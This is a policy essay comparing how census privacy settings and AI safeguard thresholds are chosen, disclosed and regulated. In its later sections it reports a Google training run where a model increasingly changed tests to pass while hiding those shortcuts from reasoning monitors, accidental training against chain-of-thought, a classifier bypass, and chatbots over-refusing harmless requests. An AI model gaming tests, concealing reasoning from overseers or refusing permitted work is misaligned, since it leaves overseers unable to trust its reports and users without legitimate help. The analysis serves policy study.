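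| Lets the developer choose and publish | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU code's safety chapter | The developer and whoever it reports to | The developer rewrites its own document | The developer, mainly for breaking its own promises |
| Requires a result | The EU duty not to block lawful uploads | The developer, until somebody complains | The developer changes it at will | The developer, after something goes wrong |
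| Names or bans a method | Order 216-26 | Whoever chooses the remaining settings | Officials issue a new order, then staff redesign the system | Often the staff, for a choice that others made |

One safeguard can fall under several of these designs. Title 13 requires a result (that nobody can identify a person in the tables) but left the Census Bureau to choose epsilon, until the Commerce Department banned the method.

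### India's ten percent label

In October 2025, India's IT ministry proposed that AI-generated pictures and videos carry a label covering at least 10 percent of their area, and that AI-generated audio carry a disclaimer during the first 10 percent of its length, according to *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields. A larger label is harder to miss but hides more of the picture. On a video 1,080 pixels high, a full-width banner would have to be at least 108 pixels high. The first tenth of an hour-long podcast is six minutes, and few listeners would sit through a disclaimer that filled it.

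Anyone could have checked whether a label met this rule by measuring it. But companies could also calculate exactly how much of the screen they would lose, and they objected. Officials considered cutting the figure to between 5 and 7 percent, according to Particle's *India Weighs Softer AI Label Rule as Consultation Enters Final Week*. TelecomLive's *MeitY to drop 10 % deepfake label for film & advertising* reported that officials also planned to exempt film and advertising.

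The final rules, published on February 10, 2026, contain no percentage and require only that platforms display labels "prominently". MyInd's *Prominent AI labels, faster takedowns* (2026) reports a senior official's explanation that technology companies had complained of having less space for content, which would make the content less appealing. MyInd quotes no study of what viewers notice. Other groups had also commented, including WITNESS (2025), a human rights organization that works with video, but the reported explanation mentions only the companies.

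Their complaint was a good argument against 10 percent but not against setting any number at all, since a label of 3 percent would have hidden very little. The change also moved the risk of a mistake from the ministry to the platforms. The ministry no longer has to defend a size, but a platform has to guess what "prominently" means and may lose some of its legal protection if it guesses wrong.

Ten weeks later the ministry proposed replacing the word. ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026) reports that a label would have to stay clearly visible for as long as the content runs, so a notice shown only in a video's opening seconds would no longer be enough. The proposal still did not specify the label's size.

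The same package would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories and guidelines to keep their immunity for what users post. An official said in August 2026 that the ministry might introduce this requirement separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry could then reintroduce a percentage in a guideline and change it without amending the rules.

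### Agencies, results and methods

An agency can usually change its number faster than a legislature can. The Census Bureau raised its announced epsilon from 12.2 to 19.61 between April and June 2021, while changing Germany's 160-character threshold would take an act of parliament. But this flexibility makes the agency an easier target for pressure, because people know it could choose a different number.

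The Bureau also held the confidential census answers, so it could test any epsilon on real data before choosing one. An agency that set a refusal rate for chatbots would need the developers' traffic to do the same. Otherwise, it would have to rely on a bank of test questions, as China does.

Lawmakers who require only a result don't have to guess the right number, and a developer can replace an old filter with a better one without asking permission. But the developer learns whether its setting was lawful only after somebody complains, and the court sees only the failures brought to it, not the millions of decisions that went unnoticed. If the law punishes platforms for every unlawful upload but never for wrongly blocking a parody, a sensible platform will filter too strictly. The EU's copyright directive tries to prevent this by forbidding both errors.

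A ban on a method is the easiest of these rules to check, since an inspector only has to find out whether the agency used it. It can also leave an agency's staff with the blame for a decision they didn't make. The Commerce Department banned noise, but Bureau staff will decide which figures to round or withhold, and a county that loses its figures will probably complain to them rather than to the department.

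### Developers that write their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute specifically on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that trains such models and has annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out which capabilities the company would treat as dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it applies.

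The law defines the catastrophes that a company must plan for, including an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't specify how strong any safeguard must be, so that depends on the company's own promises. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists a company's failure to follow its own framework among the violations for which the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million each.

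This gives companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer writes that its classifier will block 99 percent of the harmful requests in a named test, and another promises "robust safeguards". If both classifiers block 95 percent, the first developer has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although they protect the public equally well. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework, so bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine.

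California's law gives outsiders little to check. With each new frontier model, a large developer must report how much outside evaluators helped assess the model's risks, but it can truthfully answer that none did. It must also publish and explain any material change to its framework within 30 days. But if the framework contains no figures, the company may not have to change it when it retunes a classifier. Anthropic's three changes to Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026 could all have been consistent with one vaguely worded promise.

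New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. So the amendments did not add a required strength for safeguards.

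New York differs in who supervises developers. It creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive incident reports and enforce the law, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking power as broad. The department might later use that power to say what counts as an adequate safeguard, though a developer could object that the legislature required only disclosure.

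The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is more demanding. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, a developer first defines measurable levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do. It then decides which risks are acceptable, adding an "appropriate" safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for people who get around its safeguards. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, strengthen its protections and assess it again before going ahead.

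Suppose a developer accepts a model if testers get a dangerous biology answer in fewer than one of every 10,000 attempts. To allow for attackers more skilled than its testers, it aims for one in 50,000, a fivefold margin. Another developer with an equally capable model could accept one in 1,000 and use a margin of at most twofold. Both would have to justify their numbers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the code doesn't specify which numbers are right. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attack and lists filters, refusals, cleaned training data and restricted access as examples.

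The code has much better rules than the American laws on who may check a developer's work. The AI Office gets the unredacted framework and, before a model's release, a report with the developer's reasons, safety margins and test results. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Unless the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe, independent evaluators must also get free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They can therefore measure how much the safeguards add, which they couldn't do by testing only the protected version. The developer can't normally delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

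The public sees less, since developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "as necessary", according to *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an online edition by one of the people who led the drafting. The code also barely addresses over-refusal. An introductory passage encourages methods that reduce biological risks without needlessly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but the commitments set no limit on how many harmless requests a safeguard may block.

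| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required strength of safeguards | Whatever the developer's framework promises | The same | "Appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" |
| Who can check | The public reads the framework, and the state receives incident reports and risk assessments | The same, with a dedicated oversight office | The AI Office and independent evaluators |
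| How the developer revises its framework | Publishes material changes with reasons | Publishes its framework under similar rules | Reviews it at least yearly and records every change |
| Enforcement | Possible since January 2026 | Begins January 1, 2027 | Commission powers under the AI Act began August 2, 2026 |

These dates leave little enforcement to learn from. The Commission can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can use these powers even against a developer that signs the code, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore challenge a weak safety margin even if the developer had kept to its own framework. California's attorney general would find that harder, because SB 53 mainly punishes developers for broken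 promises, missing documents and false statements.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main provisions. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

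The figures match those in California's SB 53, which uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for, but the draft uses them to decide what the government must prove before it can act. A risk to 50 people is a low threshold for requiring a plan but a high one for stopping a release, because officials would have to show in advance that the harm was imminent. A test in which a biology filter missed 5 percent of harmful requests might not be enough, since it wouldn't show that anyone was about to use the answers.

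Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check the models. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to Stanciuc, Hashim's two main objections were that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and that it made dangerous models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This seems likely even with the rule on fees. Although an evaluator's payment wouldn't depend on this year's result,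 its chance of getting next year's contract might.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legal language for a few congressional offices. He added that it didn't include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also told lawmakers that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

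That wording matters because the draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But rewriting it would not answer Hashim's two objections. Mowshowitz similarly criticizes the company for adjusting details without acknowledging the central problem. A company can reasonably want a judge to review an agency's order to withdraw its product. Anthropic also had a direct interest in such a rule, since government restrictions had led it to suspend two models in June.

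### Putting a price on privacy

Whoever chooses a setting still needs a way to decide what it should be. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, proposed a rule for statistical agencies. Abowd, the Census Bureau's chief scientist, and Ian Schmutte, an economist at the University of Georgia, wrote it in their own names and not for the Bureau.

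Their rule treats epsilon like any other decision about limited resources. An agency should keep raising it as long as society gains more from better statistics than it loses in privacy, and stop when the next small increase would bring equal gains and losses. Write *A*(ε) for the accuracy that an epsilon allows, *b<sub>i</sub>* for what person *i* gains from accuracy and *c<sub>i</sub>* for what that person loses in privacy. At the best epsilon,

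$$A'(\varepsilon)\sum_i b_i'(A) \;=\; \sum_i c_i'(\varepsilon)$$

The left side is the whole population's total gain from a slightly higher epsilon, and the right side is its total loss. Both sides are totals because nobody can have their own epsilon. Everyone gets the same tables and the same privacy guarantee, much as everyone on a street gets the same lighting.

Take an invented town of 10,000 people with one published count, protected by Laplace noise. The average squared error is then 2/ε². Suppose each unit of it costs the town $5,000 in badly planned services, and each resident would pay $2 to avoid raising epsilon by one:

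| ε | Cost of errors | Cost of lost privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 |
| 4 | $625 | $80,000 | $80,625 |

The best choice is 1. It would be 2 if residents would pay only 25 cents, and 0.5 if they would pay $16.

Abowd and Schmutte's rule would have been useful in 2021, when the Bureau's committee had no target for risk. It would have required someone to put a value on the lost privacy as well as on the better figures.

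The $2 is hard to estimate. The town can estimate the cost of a wrong count from its own budget, but Bob's loss of privacy doesn't appear in any accounts. Abowd and Schmutte wanted better evidence on what people would pay for privacy and accuracy. An agency could run a survey, but the people who care most about privacy are probably the least likely to answer.

Suppose a fifth of the residents are worried about privacy and would pay $9, while the rest would pay 25 cents, for an average of $2. If 5 percent of the worried residents and half of the others answer, the survey will put the average at about 46 cents, and the town will choose an epsilon of 1.6 instead of 1. The error is fairly modest here because small counts become so inaccurate at a low epsilon that the best choice changes slowly with the average. But the town could not detect the error from the survey results. Weighting the answers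 by age or race would correct it only if concern about privacy varied along with age or race.

People who do answer may not understand what they are being asked to value. The privacy specialists whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed suggested that normal values of epsilon range from 0.001 to 20, so an ordinary resident can hardly judge how much a rise from 1 to 2 matters. A survey could instead ask about the chance that a neighbor learns someone's race or living arrangements. Residents could understand that question, but they would still have to guess how anyone might use the information in twenty years.

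Even if people's answers were measured perfectly, adding them together would ignore how the harm is distributed. The worried fifth of the town bears 90 percent of the privacy harm, and the rule allows this as long as the total comes out right. A same-sex couple with good reason to fear exposure could lose far more than they gained so that everyone else got slightly better planning. Title 13 protects each person, so an epsilon that was best for the town on average could still break the law.

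A private company often chooses the setting for AI safeguards, and its gains and losses differ from society's. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019) models a company that sells statistics protected by differential privacy, and proves that the company makes them less accurate than is best for society. Accurate statistics benefit people who never pay for them, so the company has too little reason to provide accuracy.

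A chatbot developer might set its threshold too loosely, because it loses customers when it blocks biologists but would suffer only part of the harm from an epidemic. It may instead set the threshold too strictly if one widely reported harmful answer would hurt it more than thousands of needless refusals. Blocked biologists can complain or switch to a competitor, but the possible victims of an epidemic don't know who they are, so no survey could identify them and ask what a stricter threshold would be worth to them.

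## What the cases share and where they differ

The table shows who controlled each safeguard and who was able to object. "Looser" means less protection.

| Setting | What it measures | Who chose it | Who could see its costs | Who could challenge it | Which way it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping rate, 1990 to 2010 | Share of households exchanged | Census Bureau specialists | Only the Bureau | Nobody outside | Secret |
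| Epsilon, 2020 census | Influence of one record on the tables | A Bureau committee | Users saw lost accuracy, but hardly anyone saw lost privacy | Users, through feedback, and Alabama and voters, in court | Looser, until the ban |
| China's refusal rates | Share of test questions refused | A standards committee | Providers and officials | Companies, during drafting | Set in 2025 |
| Fable 5's classifiers | Score that triggers a block | Anthropic | Users saw refusals | Users and the US government | Looser for biology, stricter and then looser for cybersecurity |
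| Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data | Security material left out | Moonshot | Only Moonshot | Nobody directly | Stricter before release |
| Germany's upload rules | Length of excerpt presumed lawful | Government and parliament | Platforms, users and rightsholders | All three, during drafting | Stricter |
| Concord agreement | No number, only existing performance | Anthropic | Publishers saw copied lyrics, users saw refusals | Only the publishers | May not become materially looser |
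| Grok's image filter | Kinds of image blocked | xAI | Victims and the public | Regulators | Stricter |
| India's AI label | Share of the picture covered | IT ministry | Companies | Anyone, in a consultation | From 10 percent to no number |

In most of these cases, the people who could see a setting's drawbacks were the ones who got it changed. The census dispute also suggests five narrower predictions, and the AI cases support some of them better than others.

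### A published setting draws fights that a hidden one escaped

The Census Bureau kept its swapping rate secret for three censuses and heard few complaints about it. After it published epsilon, thousands of scholars signed letters. But Abdu and colleagues note that "data user dissatisfaction" with an earlier safeguard, suppressed tables, after the 1970 and 1980 censuses led the Bureau to look for other methods. Those users could object without a published number because they could see the blank cells.

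AI users also object to what they can see. Biologists didn't have to know the threshold Fable 5 used to complain when it blocked a question about giraffes. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in late August 2026, with release notes that mentioned only "the latest advances from our models". Users reported that the app refused harmless creative writing and treated a question about Markdown, a simple text format, as a "security risk". The app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed. The site exists to document AI's faults, and an app's rating can fall for many reasons, so the figures don't show how much less useful the app became. But they suggest that not disclosing a setting won't prevent a dispute if people run into its effects every day.

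India's 10 percent label supports the original prediction, because companies fought the published figure until the ministry dropped it. China's published refusal rates are a poor test of it, because companies helped draft the standard and publicly defending some of the forbidden subjects could be risky.

Publishing a setting probably matters most when its effects would otherwise be invisible, as with swapping. The outcry over Fable 5's secretly weakened answers began only after people found the paragraph that disclosed them.

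Nanayakkara and Hullman see such fights as a reason to disclose the choices behind a privacy system before anyone uses it, so that competitors and others can oppose a bad plan. Google, for example, changed a plan to sort its users into narrow groups after competitors objected.

### The setting moves toward organized users who can show their losses

The census fits this prediction closely, and so does Anthropic's decision to loosen its biology safeguard after users complained. But organized groups sometimes want more protection. German press publishers wanted stricter filters and got them. The US government obtained a stricter cybersecurity classifier after Amazon researchers showed how to get past the old one.

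The direction in which an adjustable safeguard moves depends on whose losses are easy to demonstrate. In the census dispute, only lost accuracy was easy to demonstrate. With AI, people can also demonstrate failures of protection. A researcher can show a way around a filter, a music publisher can extract its own lyrics from a model, and Grok's victims could show the pictures it made of them. AI settings are therefore less likely than epsilon, the privacy setting in the census, to move in only one direction.

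AI developers can also give different users different settings, while the Bureau had to publish the same tables for everyone. Google Cloud's documentation lists a version of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model called "Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive" beside the ordinary one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers a trusted-access program called Fairwind. Anthropic has similar programs for security teams and biologists.

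These arrangements can satisfy professional users without weakening the safeguard for everybody else. But they remove the most effective critics of the default setting. Once a university laboratory has its own version, it has little reason to campaign for the student or retired doctor who still gets refusals.

### The parties cannot agree on a yardstick

The census dispute never produced an agreed measure of privacy. Terada and colleagues show that the usual way of reporting epsilon can rank two systems in the wrong order. They compare Laplace noise with bell-curve noise of equal variance, so both make a count equally inaccurate on average. Converting both guarantees to an epsilon with a small delta can make one type of noise look more private even though it lets an attacker detect more at the false positive rate being considered.

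More computing can settle part of this disagreement. *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* treats the exact privacy loss of the later census file as a well-defined mathematical problem. An earlier approach needed about 1,000 processor hours for one division of the budget, and the file involves 946 distinct pairs of divisions. At that rate, the whole calculation would take a single processor more than a century, so the paper offers a faster method.

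Calculation can't settle which kind of risk matters, though. Nanayakkara and Hullman explain that differential privacy limits relative risk, or how much more likely an attacker is to learn something because of the published data. Many people care more about absolute risk, the chance that the attacker learns it at all. Suppose one table raises that chance from one in a million to three in a million, and another raises it from 30 to 60 percent. Most people would worry far more about the second table, even though it only doubles the risk while the first triples it.

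Developers and regulators agree somewhat more about what to measure in AI. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an analysis of how one stage of training shapes Google's models, uses tests that count unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. China's standard counts almost the same two errors. But the Gemini tests use harmless prompts that look harmful, which a model will refuse far more often than ordinary requests. Two developers could therefore report refusal rates that aren't comparable because they tested different kinds of harmless prompts.

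Agreement is easier to reach before a release than after it. Nanayakkara and Hullman recommend that officials and data users settle "acceptance criteria", the features that protected data must preserve, in advance. They cite a release of artificial records from Israel's register of live births as an example. A regulator could likewise agree in advance with hospitals, for example, on medical questions that a chatbot must answer.

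### People misread the number, or meet it without serving its purpose

Critics of the census treated the ratio of 328 million as the odds of disclosure, and the Bureau's own newsletter confused 5 percent with five percentage points. AI figures are easy to misread in similar ways. Part of Anthropic's 60 percent drop in cybersecurity interventions came from a decision to allow more, although the figure sounded like the result of a more accurate classifier.

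Google reported a case in which a measure improved while the problem behind it got worse. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as a model changing a test so that its faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

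According to the passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions also rose by 26 percent. If shortcuts themselves increased at the same rate, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have believed the model was cheating much less.

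The 61 percent figure measures how often the model used words associated with shortcuts, so it is also easy to misread. On the same assumption, the number of shortcuts the model mentioned would have fallen by only 10 percent, from 888 to about 801.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. In a similar run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. Google gives the small run as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

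Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of a Mythos model's written reasoning to the signal that rewards or penalizes it. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. It shows how easily a developer can train against its own warning signs, though it doesn't prove that these models learned to hide anything. However, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that light pressure of this kind could make models more capable and better behaved.

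No law required Google's penalty. A company also differs from a model in training because its staff can care about a rule's purpose. But a legal target such as China's refusal rate could put similar pressure on a developer, which might train its chatbot to pass the test without making it much safer on other questions. Nanayakkara and Hullman warn of "privacy theater", in which an organization adopts differential privacy but makes such weak choices that it only appears to protect privacy.

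A second measure makes this harder. Google found the problem because it examined the model's solutions as well as its reasoning. The questions a chatbot must answer in China's test serve a similar purpose.

### A fight over the setting can become a fight over the method

The Department of Commerce responded to the complaints about noise by prohibiting it entirely, though it could have ordered the Bureau to use less. The order also covered noise that had played no part in the dispute. For example, according to a post on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, the Bureau had used noise since 2002 in its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of statistics on local jobs.

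Georgetown CCF writes in *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) that the order overrode the agencies' technical experts and that it knows of no precedent for this. But the Census Bureau says it gave the Department "technical guidance". Both could be true, since staff can advise on how to carry out a decision they wouldn't have made. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked whether the Department had enough evidence and consulted enough experts.

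Oddly, the order still lets Bureau employees use noise in journal articles and working papers if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. The Department's objection to noise in official statistics therefore apparently does not rest on a belief that the method is unsound for research.

The AI cases support this prediction least. Poland challenged the entire duty to filter uploads, but the EU's highest court upheld it. Germany changed its limits several times but kept the system. Anthropic retrained its classifiers within weeks or months, before a campaign against using classifiers at all could develop. The authorities that took the strongest action against an AI company targeted the product rather than the safeguard, as Indonesia and Malaysia did when they blocked Grok.

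But these authorities were responding to protection that was too weak, while the census critics complained that protection did too much damage. A closer parallel would be if lawmakers responded to users' frustration with refusals by banning chatbots from refusing certain requests, but none of the governments in these cases has passed such a law.

### How typical was the census?

Nanayakkara and Hullman give policymakers questions for deciding whether differential privacy suits a particular purpose. In their view, it fits best when someone has to publish the data, the uses are known in advance and people naturally reason about the worst case. It is also cheaper and quicker to adopt when the data have a simple structure and no figures have to stay exact.

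The 2020 census clearly met only the requirement to publish. Its uses ranged from redistricting to social research that nobody had planned yet. The Bureau also had to invent an algorithm that handled six levels of geography and left some counts exact. Much of the trouble may therefore have come from how hard this particular job was. A law that required differential privacy for a single, well-defined set of statistics might cause far less conflict.

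The census also differs from AI because the Bureau had a legal duty to publish. It had to release the redistricting data even if a privacy problem remained unsolved, whereas a developer can usually delay a model or leave out a feature. This favors stricter demands on AI, because a company that can't meet them has a lawful alternative.

### Proof and adaptable attackers

A legal limit on epsilon means the same thing over time, but a required block rate does not, because people invent new requests. This is a reason to write regular tests into a statute rather than a fixed block rate.

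Measured rates are easier to debate in public than epsilon. Nanayakkara and Hullman note that epsilon has no units and doesn't translate directly into real-world outcomes, so even policy experts find it hard to reason about. A nurse can understand what it means for a chatbot to refuse one in twenty harmless medical questions. If developers published such figures, users could argue about them with a better idea of what they were asking for than most people had in the census dispute in 2021.

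A bigger difference is that differential privacy has a rule for adding up what repeated releases reveal, but a refusal rate has no comparable rule for an attacker's repeated attempts. If a filter blocks 95 percent of attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, somebody who tries ten times will succeed at least once about 40 percent of the time, and somebody who tries a hundred times will almost certainly succeed. But real attempts aren't independent, and a person who finds wording that works can reuse and share it.

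The Census Bureau can't stop anyone from analyzing a table it has already published, but an AI developer can watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Google's safety report lists account enforcement among its protections. A regulator should therefore judge a developer's whole system, including how it handles persistent users, not only the threshold of one filter.

Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI than it was in the 2020 census, because detailed knowledge of a classifier may help people get around it. This weakens the case for publishing exactly how the classifier works, but not the case for publishing how often it fails or letting an outside evaluator examine it.

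### Mistakes, incentives and the kind of harm

The Bureau releases census data once a decade and can't take them back, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change a threshold the same day. An initial mistake by the company therefore usually does less harm, which is a reason to try a setting, measure the results and correct it. But this doesn't apply to open-weight models, or to dangerous instructions that somebody has already read.

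The people choosing the setting also have different incentives. The Bureau earned nothing from a higher epsilon, but a company whose AI refuses too many requests loses customers. Independent checks are therefore more important for AI than they were for the census. Companies do sometimes tighten their safeguards, as Google did with Gemini's filters even though users disliked the change.

Public control can make a safeguard easier to abolish suddenly. The Department of Commerce could ban noise with an internal order because the Census Bureau is part of the Department. A government usually needs a statute or a court to force such a change on a private company, so AI safeguards should be harder to abolish suddenly. Governments do sometimes have faster tools, as with the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

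Nanayakkara and Hullman think worst-case reasoning is natural when the possible consequences are immense, for example when protecting whistleblowers. In other cases, people often prefer to plan for the most likely outcome. The census offered a worst-case guarantee against a harm that most residents would probably judge by its likely effects, such as a neighbor learning their race. For AI safeguards against biological weapons, the possible harm calls for a worst-case guarantee, but developers can offer only rates measured in tests.

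This favors much stricter settings for the most dangerous requests than for ordinary ones, instead of a single refusal rate for everything a chatbot does. The argument is weaker if an attacker can get the same help from another model, and Nanayakkara and Hullman tell policymakers to ask what an attacker could already learn from other sources.

Severe misuse could also change who has political influence. An attack carried out with a chatbot's help would have identifiable victims, unlike a leak of census answers, and the victims' families could demand stricter safeguards as effectively as towns demanded a higher epsilon. Until such an attack happens, though, the users who meet refusals every day can give regulators much more evidence than the people those refusals might protect.
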